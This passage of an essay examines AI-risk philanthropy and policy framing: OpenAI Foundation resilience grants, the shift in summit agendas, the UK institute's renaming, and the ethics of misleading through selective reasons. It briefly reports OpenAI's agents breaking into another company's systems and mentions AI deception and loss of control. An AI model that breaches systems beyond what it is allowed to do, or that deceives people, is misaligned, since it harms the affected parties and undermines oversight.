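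But scale matters at least as much. Cities could learn from a fire that destroyed a neighbouring city, and engineers learned from electrocutions that killed one person at a time. The comparison therefore suits harms that come as many small incidents, such as fraud or ransomware. It is less reassuring about an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, where the first serious failure could also be the worst.

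### The missing grant list

On 1 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on AI resilience. On 5 November, none of the ten headlines on the foundation's news page announced a resilience grant. Individual recipients may have announced their own grants, but without a full list, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million is for severe scenarios, ordinary harms or both.

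The foundation has been quicker to describe its other giving. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets and names some recipients, including OpenADMET, which will test how well AI predicts what the body does with a drug. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 non-profits that share $50 million for community services, arts and local journalism. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* reports that the foundation's largest gift by September was $100 million to a group that helps people get treatment for hepatitis C.

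The delay may have innocent causes. Disclosing a grant to defend water utilities could show attackers which ones are weak, and contracts with new organisations take time. But these reasons don't explain why even the split between the four areas is missing.

The totals still allow a rough comparison over time. In 2024 the non-profit gave away about $7.6 million, and Observer identifies two AI safety grants worth $1.95 million together, or about 26%. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) put the next year's giving at about $41 million, of which $40.5 million, or nearly 99%, was community grants. In December 2026 TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* put the grants approved over the previous eight months at $1 billion. If that total includes the $130 million for resilience and no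 other resilience grants, the share is 13%.

So the share of giving that went to AI risk was probably lower in 2026 than in 2024, while the amount rose more than sixtyfold. Someone worried about catastrophes would usually accept a smaller share of a much larger total, but the 2024 grants were for AI safety research, and the $130 million also has to cover chatbots' effects on teenagers. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team expected the outcome to depend mainly on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and that he and his colleagues now consider it one part of the puzzle. The stated purpose has therefore widened, but whether money for severe risks has been diluted depends on how the $130 million is split, which has not been published.

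The foundation counts AI's effects on the economy as part of resilience but is funding work on them through a separate programme. This should limit dilution, because retraining schemes won't draw on the same $130 million as respirators.

### OpenAI's 14 policy grants

In August 2026 OpenAI (the company, not the foundation) announced grants that can be sorted by topic. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes 14 projects chosen from more than 400 responses to a call for proposals, nine on economic opportunity and five on resilience. The projects share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, and will run for six months.

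This section classifies projects by their stated output, regardless of the organisation's reputation. Projects address severe scenarios if their output concerns biological threats, loss of control over AI or a similar disaster. They address ordinary harms if their output concerns harms already visible or expected soon, including lost income, unequal gains and falling tax revenue. Projects that do both appear in both categories, and those whose descriptions name no harm from AI are left unclassified.

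| Group | Recipient and output |
|---|---|
| Severe scenarios (3) | Institute for Security and Technology: warning signs and responses for AI that improves itself out of control |
| | Nuclear Threat Initiative: a way to share information on AI and biological risk across borders |
| | Council on Strategic Risks: training in AI safety and human control for national security staff |
| Ordinary harms (6) | American Enterprise Institute and Urban: plans for disruption to jobs |
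| | Centre for European Policy Studies: safety nets and a fairer spread of gains |
| | European Centre for International Political Economy: wider ownership of productive assets |
| | Progressive Policy Institute: portable benefits and insurance for lost livelihoods |
| | Tax Foundation: taxes for an economy with less labour income |
| | Windfall Trust: working groups on economic policy |
| Both (0) | None |
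| Unclassified (5) | Abundance Institute: state policies for supplying power to data centres |
| | Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada: AI in mathematical research |
| | Hospital das Clínicas, São Paulo: a system for organising patient records |
| | Nanyang Technological University: simulations of how households respond to government policy |
| | Yonsei University: ratings of oversight in South Korea's parliament |

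A few of these classifications are judgement calls. The Council on Strategic Risks mentions no particular disaster, and a stricter rule would leave it unclassified. The Windfall Trust's scenarios might include an economic collapse bad enough to put it in a more severe category. Reclassifying either would still leave between two and four of the 14 projects focused on severe scenarios.

All three projects on severe scenarios are listed under OpenAI's resilience heading, so the label does partly refer to work on such scenarios. The other two projects under that heading, from Nanyang and Yonsei, are about improving government. Better government may help a country cope with almost anything, but counting such a general benefit as resilience makes the term too broad.

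These grants aren't an example of co-benefit framing, because no project falls under both categories. OpenAI announced the grants together, but they fund separate work on separate dangers, so a report on taxes can't dilute the content of a report on bioweapons. The topics compete for money earlier, when the budget is divided, and OpenAI hasn't published the individual grant amounts.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's project shows how modest the outputs are. In Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*, Hayley Severance, who helps run the organisation's biological programme, says laboratories and AI developers are unsure what they can legally tell each other about biological risks because the rules differ between countries. Her team will look for the legal barriers and then design a basic system for sharing information. The system could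 help prevent an attack or speed up the response, but only if governments and companies later build and use it.

Scientific American also says that each recipient can get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI itself announced up to $1 million across all the projects, which is the safer figure. The two totals could differ by as much as $13 million, far more than the cash.

### OpenAI's interest in how people describe AI risk

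OpenAI sells the technology whose risks these programmes are meant to reduce. If politicians come to see AI as like electricity, dangerous at first and then made safe by layers of protection, they have less reason to stop its development. Resilience also shifts some of the work and cost from the developer to everyone else.

The foundation shares that interest. At the end of 2025 it had about $167 billion in assets, nearly all of it in OpenAI equity and rights to OpenAI shares. A 1% fall in the value of those holdings would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to give away in 2026.

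Some of the company's own resilience work also promotes its products. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May that vetted developers and American government partners would get wider access to a biological model, GPT-Rosalind. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported a pledge of AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services, starting in the United States. The pledge came less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. These tools may make a water utility much safer and also turn it into a long-term customer. By contrast, the foundation lets its community grantees use any company's AI or none.

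Critics have suspected the OpenAI Foundation of a public-relations motive since its first community grants. In the forum thread *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants* (2025), one commenter thought the money had gone to as many politicians' constituencies as possible. The commenter was guessing from a list of recipients, and an open call for community groups across the country might produce a similar list anyway.

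Other evidence suggests that the interest doesn't explain everything. Zaremba names engineered pandemics first and writes plainly about models that deceive people, which a company trying to hide severe risks would probably avoid. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on alignment and for taking the danger of an AI takeover seriously, to its board. OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that its money won't influence which projects are selected. In the same statement OpenAI called "AI resilience" essential alongside iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from their use.

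The grant list, once published, would be better evidence than any of these statements. Spending the model-safety money on independent evaluators who can recommend delaying an OpenAI release would look less self-interested than spending it only on defences that let releases continue, though those defences might still be worth having.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and the benefits of AI, but it concentrated on these models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to safety as stated goals. Sixteen companies also promised there to define the level of risk at which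 they would hold back a model.

The subject had changed by February 2025, when France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and the final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its signatories praised the earlier work on safety, but their priorities were access, jobs, competition, the environment and trustworthy AI. They singled out the risk to the integrity of information. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had seven themes, including safe and trusted AI. Another theme had "resilience" in its title but was largely about AI systems that use less energy and other resources, which has little to do with surviving a catastrophe.

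For someone who valued Bletchley because it put extinction-level danger in front of heads of government, this is drift, because the meetings grew while the share of the agenda devoted to that danger shrank. Co-benefit framing can't be blamed, though. Britain had secured the first summit by talking openly about catastrophe, but that didn't commit later hosts to the same agenda.

Each host had its own reasons for the change. France wanted AI companies to invest there, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of planned private investment. India wanted poorer countries to get access to the technology. The guest list also grew, and governments without a frontier AI company have more to say about jobs and computing power than about testing unreleased models. They may not have attended without a wider agenda, and if so, widening it was as much a justified change as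 drift.

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 explains less of the Paris summit's agenda, because France had picked the word "action" in 2024, before the American election. Rivalry over investment and a change of host can account for the agenda without him. But his government made it harder for anyone to bring safety back. Vice-President J.D. Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States didn't sign the statement.

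Britain didn't sign the Paris summit statement either. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Three days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### How the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. Its founding plan covered misuse, loss of control, the security of AI systems, and effects on society such as bias. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government promised that it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and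 would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute therefore kept its work on severe risks and gave less attention to some ordinary ones. Supporters worried about biased algorithms lost more than those worried about engineered pathogens. The new remit still included harms that are already common, such as fraud and child abuse, and the institute gained a team on criminal misuse.

How much changed in practice is disputable. Testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, for example, involves the same work under either name. Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the government mostly renamed existing work to suit new politics.

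Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and wanted AI to bring economic growth, and the press release presented security as a condition for it. On the day of the announcement, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers may have been partly trying to please Washington, since the announcement came so soon after Vance's speech. But no official statement confirms this, and ministers who already wanted growth could have dropped the word "safety" without American pressure.

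The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when Trump's commerce department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the new centre to help industry and avoid burdensome regulation, but also to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In both countries, work on severe misuse survived a change of government when officials described it as national security. The two countries are allies and acted within four months of each other, so they aren't independent cases and offer at most weak evidence that the framing helped.

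Security language also has a drawback for people whose main fear is an AI system that nobody can control. It suggests an enemy, such as a terrorist or a hostile state, which makes it harder to apply to a system that goes wrong without one. The British institute has nevertheless kept funding research on that problem. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had more than £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution, for grants typically between £50,000 and £1 million in fields from cryptography to game theory.

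## Whether giving other people's reasons is honest

An advocate who fears an engineered pandemic can ask a school board for air filters by talking only about sick days. The board may get good filters at a fair price and never learn why she asked. If a member later finds out and feels tricked, the advocate can reply that everything she said was true. Whether that defence is good enough depends on what she let the board believe and what she got it to pay for.

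### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Saul roughly defines lying as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, and deliberately misleading as saying something true in order to give the audience a false belief. A speaker who isn't a statistician could lie by calling herself an expert on statistics, or mislead by truthfully mentioning that she has appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel.

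Suppose a board member asks the advocate whether she came because of pandemics. She lies if she says no, and she misleads if she gives a true answer that isn't her reason, such as that her son missed two weeks of school last winter. If nobody asks and she presents only attendance figures, she is selecting what to mention, as anyone with ten minutes to speak has to do. Selection becomes deception when she knows the board has a false belief that matters to its decision and she doesn't correct it. This could happen if the chair thanked her for caring only about attendance and she said nothing.

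Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else is equal, though many people think it is less bad. For example, a dying patient might ask her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw the son yesterday, when he was well, but knows that he died soon afterwards. The doctor could lie by saying "He's fine", or mislead her by saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true. Either way, she would wrongly believe that her son is well. On Saul's view, the true answer is morally no better than the lie.

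*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's argument with Seana Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong. Shiffrin worries that lies damage an ability everybody needs, that of learning what other people think by listening to them. But even if lying is worse than misleading, misleading can be a serious wrong, so the advocate can't clear herself of wrongdoing just by showing that each of her sentences was true.

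### How people judge someone who misled them with the truth

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied this kind of deception, which they call paltering, in negotiations (*Artful Paltering*, 2017). In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial use. The buyer's firm built housing but planned to use this site commercially, and the researchers had the students ask about its plans. Some buyers told the truth, others said they would build homes, and the palterers said, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

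Students who heard the truth would accept an average of $53.6 million. Those who heard the palter would accept $46.5 million, and those who heard the lie $45.2 million. The researchers then revealed the buyer's real plan and asked the students to rate how honest the buyer had been, from 1 to 7. Truthful buyers scored 5.99, palterers 2.98 and liars 2.32.

The experiment found no statistically significant difference between palterers and liars, but it was small. The 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.2 points in the liars' favour to 1.5 points in the palterers' favour. The students may have judged palterers slightly more favourably than liars, but still far less favourably than people who told the truth. An online version with 155 participants also found no significant difference between palterers and liars in how unethical they seemed or how much participants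 would trust them afterwards.

When 98 pairs negotiated online, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it 2.8. An advocate who feels that she was basically honest is therefore a poor judge of whether the board will agree.

In another study, 255 people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and misleading the buyer about it. They judged their own conduct more harshly if the buyer had asked about the engine, rating it 2.74 out of 7 for ethics, versus 3.41 if not. According to the abstract, the people deceived made this judgement, but every participant was in the seller's role.

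One co-author, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university found that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, a finding she denies. Her collaborators record who handled the data for this paper on a Many Co-Authors page, *Living #49*. Three of the other four authors say there that she helped collect data only for a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth says he doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

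These findings may not apply fully to advocacy. The students lost money because they believed something false. A board that buys worthwhile filters doesn't lose money in that way, so it may be more forgiving. But people expect some dishonesty from a property developer and may not expect it from a parent at a school meeting.

### What philosophers require of public reasons

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), John Rawls discusses what reasons citizens owe one another when they disagree about religion and morality. He says they exercise political power properly only if they sincerely believe the reasons they would offer are sufficient, and reasonably think other citizens might accept them. The reason they give doesn't have to be the one that matters most to them. An advocate who mainly fears a pandemic can pass this test when she argues that the filters would reduce sick days,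 as long as she believes that benefit alone would justify the cost.

Rawls also allows people to argue from premises they don't hold, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. An atheist might show a religious neighbour that the neighbour's own faith supports toleration. Rawls thinks that to be sincere, the speaker must say openly that she doesn't hold the premises. An advocate who doubts the attendance figures could tell the board so, and add that anyone who trusts the figures has a good reason to buy.

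Rawls's rules cover only constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and they bind judges, officials and candidates for office, so they don't apply to a campaign group or a ventilation budget. Even if they did, they would give advocates little reason to keep quiet about their own reasons. Rawls asks people not to rest laws on religious or philosophical doctrines alone, but the claim that an engineered virus could spread through schools is factual, and anyone can examine it. Concern for future people isn't clearly ruled out either, since Rawls's examples of political values include the blessings of liberty for "ourselves and our posterity".

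In *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2010), the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman defends a sincerity requirement, under which people should justify political decisions in public with shared reasons they really believe. He rejects a stricter rule, which would also require those reasons to motivate the speaker, and a looser one that would require sincerity only in private. He argues mainly that giving real reasons in public leads to better decisions. In the filter example, if the advocate never mentions pandemics, nobody can tell her that the filter she recommends is far too weak for one.

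A person can be sincere without being fully open. *Judicial Sincerity*, an article on how judges explain their rulings, distinguishes sincerity from candour and concludes that a sincere justification is enough, even if more candour would be desirable. Similarly, an advocate can be sincere in what she says about sick days without telling the board all her views.

Some philosophers think Schwartzman and Rawls ask too much when they require shared reasons. Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, argues that a law can be legitimate even if citizens support it for different reasons. On a rival view, this is insincere. If Alf thinks Betty's reason is false, its proponents say, he must think the law isn't justified to her, so he manipulates her by relying on that reason. Billingham answers that Deborah can see that Charles's Jewish faith gives him a reason not to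 eat pork, given his beliefs, even though she doesn't share them. In the same way, Alf can sincerely say the law is justified to Betty.

Billingham argues that Alf manipulates Betty if he appeals to a reason of hers that rests on information he knows to be false. Suppose a care-home manager is sure that purifiers will prevent winter infections, and an advocate has read the English trial that found no clear benefit. The trial doesn't prove the manager wrong, but the advocate can't honestly rely on the manager's confidence without mentioning the trial.

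A more permissive view would replace sincerity with honesty, as the title of Carey's *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* suggests. On this view, an official may offer Ben reasons she finds insufficient, as long as she tells him so. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* replies that this might be enough between private citizens, but that officials are trustees of power that belongs to everyone, so they have to decide on grounds that other citizens can assess. An official who manipulates people is still doing so if she admits it.

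### Four questions for an advocate

The stated benefit must be real and must be enough to justify the cost. This combines Rawls's requirement of sufficiency with Billingham's limit on using false information. If the benefit meets both conditions, the board has made a good purchase even if it never learns what else the advocate had in mind. Otherwise, the advocate is getting people to pay for something they have no adequate reason to buy. She must also be honest about uncertainty, because a benefit that might be zero is a weaker reason than a firmly established one.

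One test is whether the advocate's unstated reason changes the design or price of what they recommend. Suppose an ordinary purifier costs $16 a pupil, and the advocate recommends a $40 model because it would also help in a pandemic. A school with 500 pupils would spend an extra $12,000 for a purpose nobody had mentioned to its board. Fewer sick days might justify the whole $20,000 if they are valuable enough, but the board would still have chosen the cheaper model if it had understood the difference. *Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, applies a similar test to a person who opposes affirmative action but would not oppose it, or would oppose it less strongly, if they did not dislike black people. Wanting to prevent a pandemic is nothing to be ashamed of, but it can also determine what an advocate asks for when they give only other reasons.

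Giving other people's reasons can mislead an audience that believes it is hearing the speaker's main reason. People don't usually assume this about a lobbyist, and they may not care what motivates a consultant. But a board is likely to assume that a parent who talks about sick children came because of them. An advocate whose group has "pandemic" in its name has already corrected that impression, at least for anyone who sees the name on the agenda.

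One test of honesty is whether the speaker would answer plainly if asked about their own reasons. Chrisman (2022), in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, distinguishes sincerity from the responsibility to back up what one says when challenged. An advocate who would say "Yes, I'm mainly worried about pandemics, but these are worth buying anyway" has withheld their main reason but remains willing to discuss it. However, an advocate can easily promise to answer and then steer every conversation away from the question, and an audience that suspects nothing will never ask. Willingness to answer is therefore not enough when listeners have a false belief that the speaker could correct in a sentence.

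### Three cases

Applying the questions to three kinds of advocacy gives different results.

| Question | Advocate who tells a school board only about sick days | Child-safety campaign whose organisers mainly want rules on catastrophic risk | Official with a cost-benefit case who privately holds the long-term one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the benefit true and sufficient? | Arguably, if she admits how thin the evidence is | Yes, for a well-drafted child-safety law | Only if the measure passes on defensible estimates |
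| Would the unstated reason change the design or price? | Not if she asks for an ordinary filter | Probably, in the choice of bill and of compromises | Not if she accepts the limits that the analysis sets |
| Does the audience think it hears the main reason? | Often | Almost always | Rarely |
| Would a plain answer be costly? | Probably not | Yes, because parents might leave | A little, if critics distrust longtermists |

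The advocate at the school board can honestly keep her fear of pandemics to herself if she asks for an ordinary filter, because the fear changes neither the product nor the price, and the board loses nothing by not knowing about it. But it would not be honest to quietly specify a stronger filter. She could fix this by saying that the extra capacity is for pandemics and pricing it separately, which would also let the board refuse it.

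The child-safety campaign is the hardest to defend, even though its stated benefit may be the most convincing. Legislators have a good reason to protect children whoever asks them to, and the coalition could be an incompletely theorized agreement if everyone in it knows that motives differ. But the parents give their time, and sometimes the story of a child's death, to organisers who they believe share their aim. If a legislature offered strict rules on chatbots for children in exchange for the campaign dropping its demands on frontier models, the parents would probably accept. Organisers who refused would be using the parents' grief for a purpose the parents hadn't agreed to.

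The Seismic Foundation staff who proposed this kind of campaign published their strategy, so they can't have meant to keep it secret. But a parent at a rally is unlikely to have read it, so the organisers would have to explain it to people when recruiting them, before those people had given anything.

The official can usually make her case honestly. Few people take a cost-benefit analysis as a statement of the analyst's deepest convictions, and citizens can check it without knowing what she thinks about future generations. Her private view could still affect the result by influencing which assumptions she chooses. Shulman and Thornley's favourable assumptions, for example, give a benefit about 12 times as large as their cautious ones. If she chose the favourable ones because she secretly gave enormous weight to the distant future, she would be presenting a long-term argument as a neutral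 calculation. She can guard against this by also publishing the cautious result and by dropping measures that fail the cost-benefit test, as Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to do even in private. As a trustee of public power, she also has a stronger duty than the other two to give reasons that citizens can assess.

All three would be at fault under the stricter rule that Schwartzman rejects, because none of them acts mainly on the reason they give. That seems too harsh on the advocate with her ordinary filter. The rule would also make much of normal politics wrong, such as when a minister supports a good hospital partly to win a marginal seat.

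### What exposure costs

Even an advocate who thinks it is permissible to stay silent about her main reason has to consider what happens if a school board discovers it. Suppose she speaks to 20 boards, and that 50% would buy filters if she mentioned only sick days but 40% would if she also mentioned pandemics. Leaving out pandemics then gains her two purchases. If each meeting carries a 5% chance that her main reason becomes public in an embarrassing way, the chance that this happens at least once is about 64%. Silence is then worthwhile only if exposure would lose her fewer than about three purchases.

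The invented gap of ten percentage points may overstate what the advocate gains by keeping quiet. When researchers changed the stated reason for climate policy, support hardly moved, and if the same is true of filters, she has little to gain. She is also likely to underestimate the loss, because some of it falls on other people. A board that feels misled may distrust the next advocate, even one who is open from the start. She could also be found out without a leak. Soares thinks listeners grow suspicious whenever a proposal doesn't fit its stated reason.

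### Accusations of hidden motives in AI policy

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Critics feared that the fellows were part of a network that would turn Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules on present harms. They also cited the funder's ties with leading AI companies. Horizon says it takes no positions on policy and its funders have no say in which fellows it chooses or where they work.

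The concern about the fellows was that people negotiating a bill might not know who paid the adviser in the room or what the funder hoped for. Politico didn't show that any fellow had given a false reason for a policy. The concern extends beyond people who fear catastrophe. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. A rule requiring fellows to disclose their funders would deal with both arrangements without anyone having to guess at motives.

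In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53 partly because it spared smaller developers, and that it would prefer a single national standard. A rule can reduce a real danger and also help a large company, so legislators can learn more by asking whether the rule is justified on its stated grounds than by debating Anthropic's intentions.

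The suspicion continued in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using the language of effective altruism as a cover for forcing its views on the armed forces. Amodei replied that the company objected only to those two uses and that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards. Anthropic denied that the gift was self-serving, saying the rules it wanted would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

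Groups with nothing to sell have faced similar charges. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small organisation that had worked on SB 53, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him in its legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had backed Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin replied that Musk was not funding Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Calvin could answer the question about Musk with a plain no, but organisers who had recruited parents to a child-safety campaign mainly out of their own fear of extinction would find a question about their motives much harder to answer.
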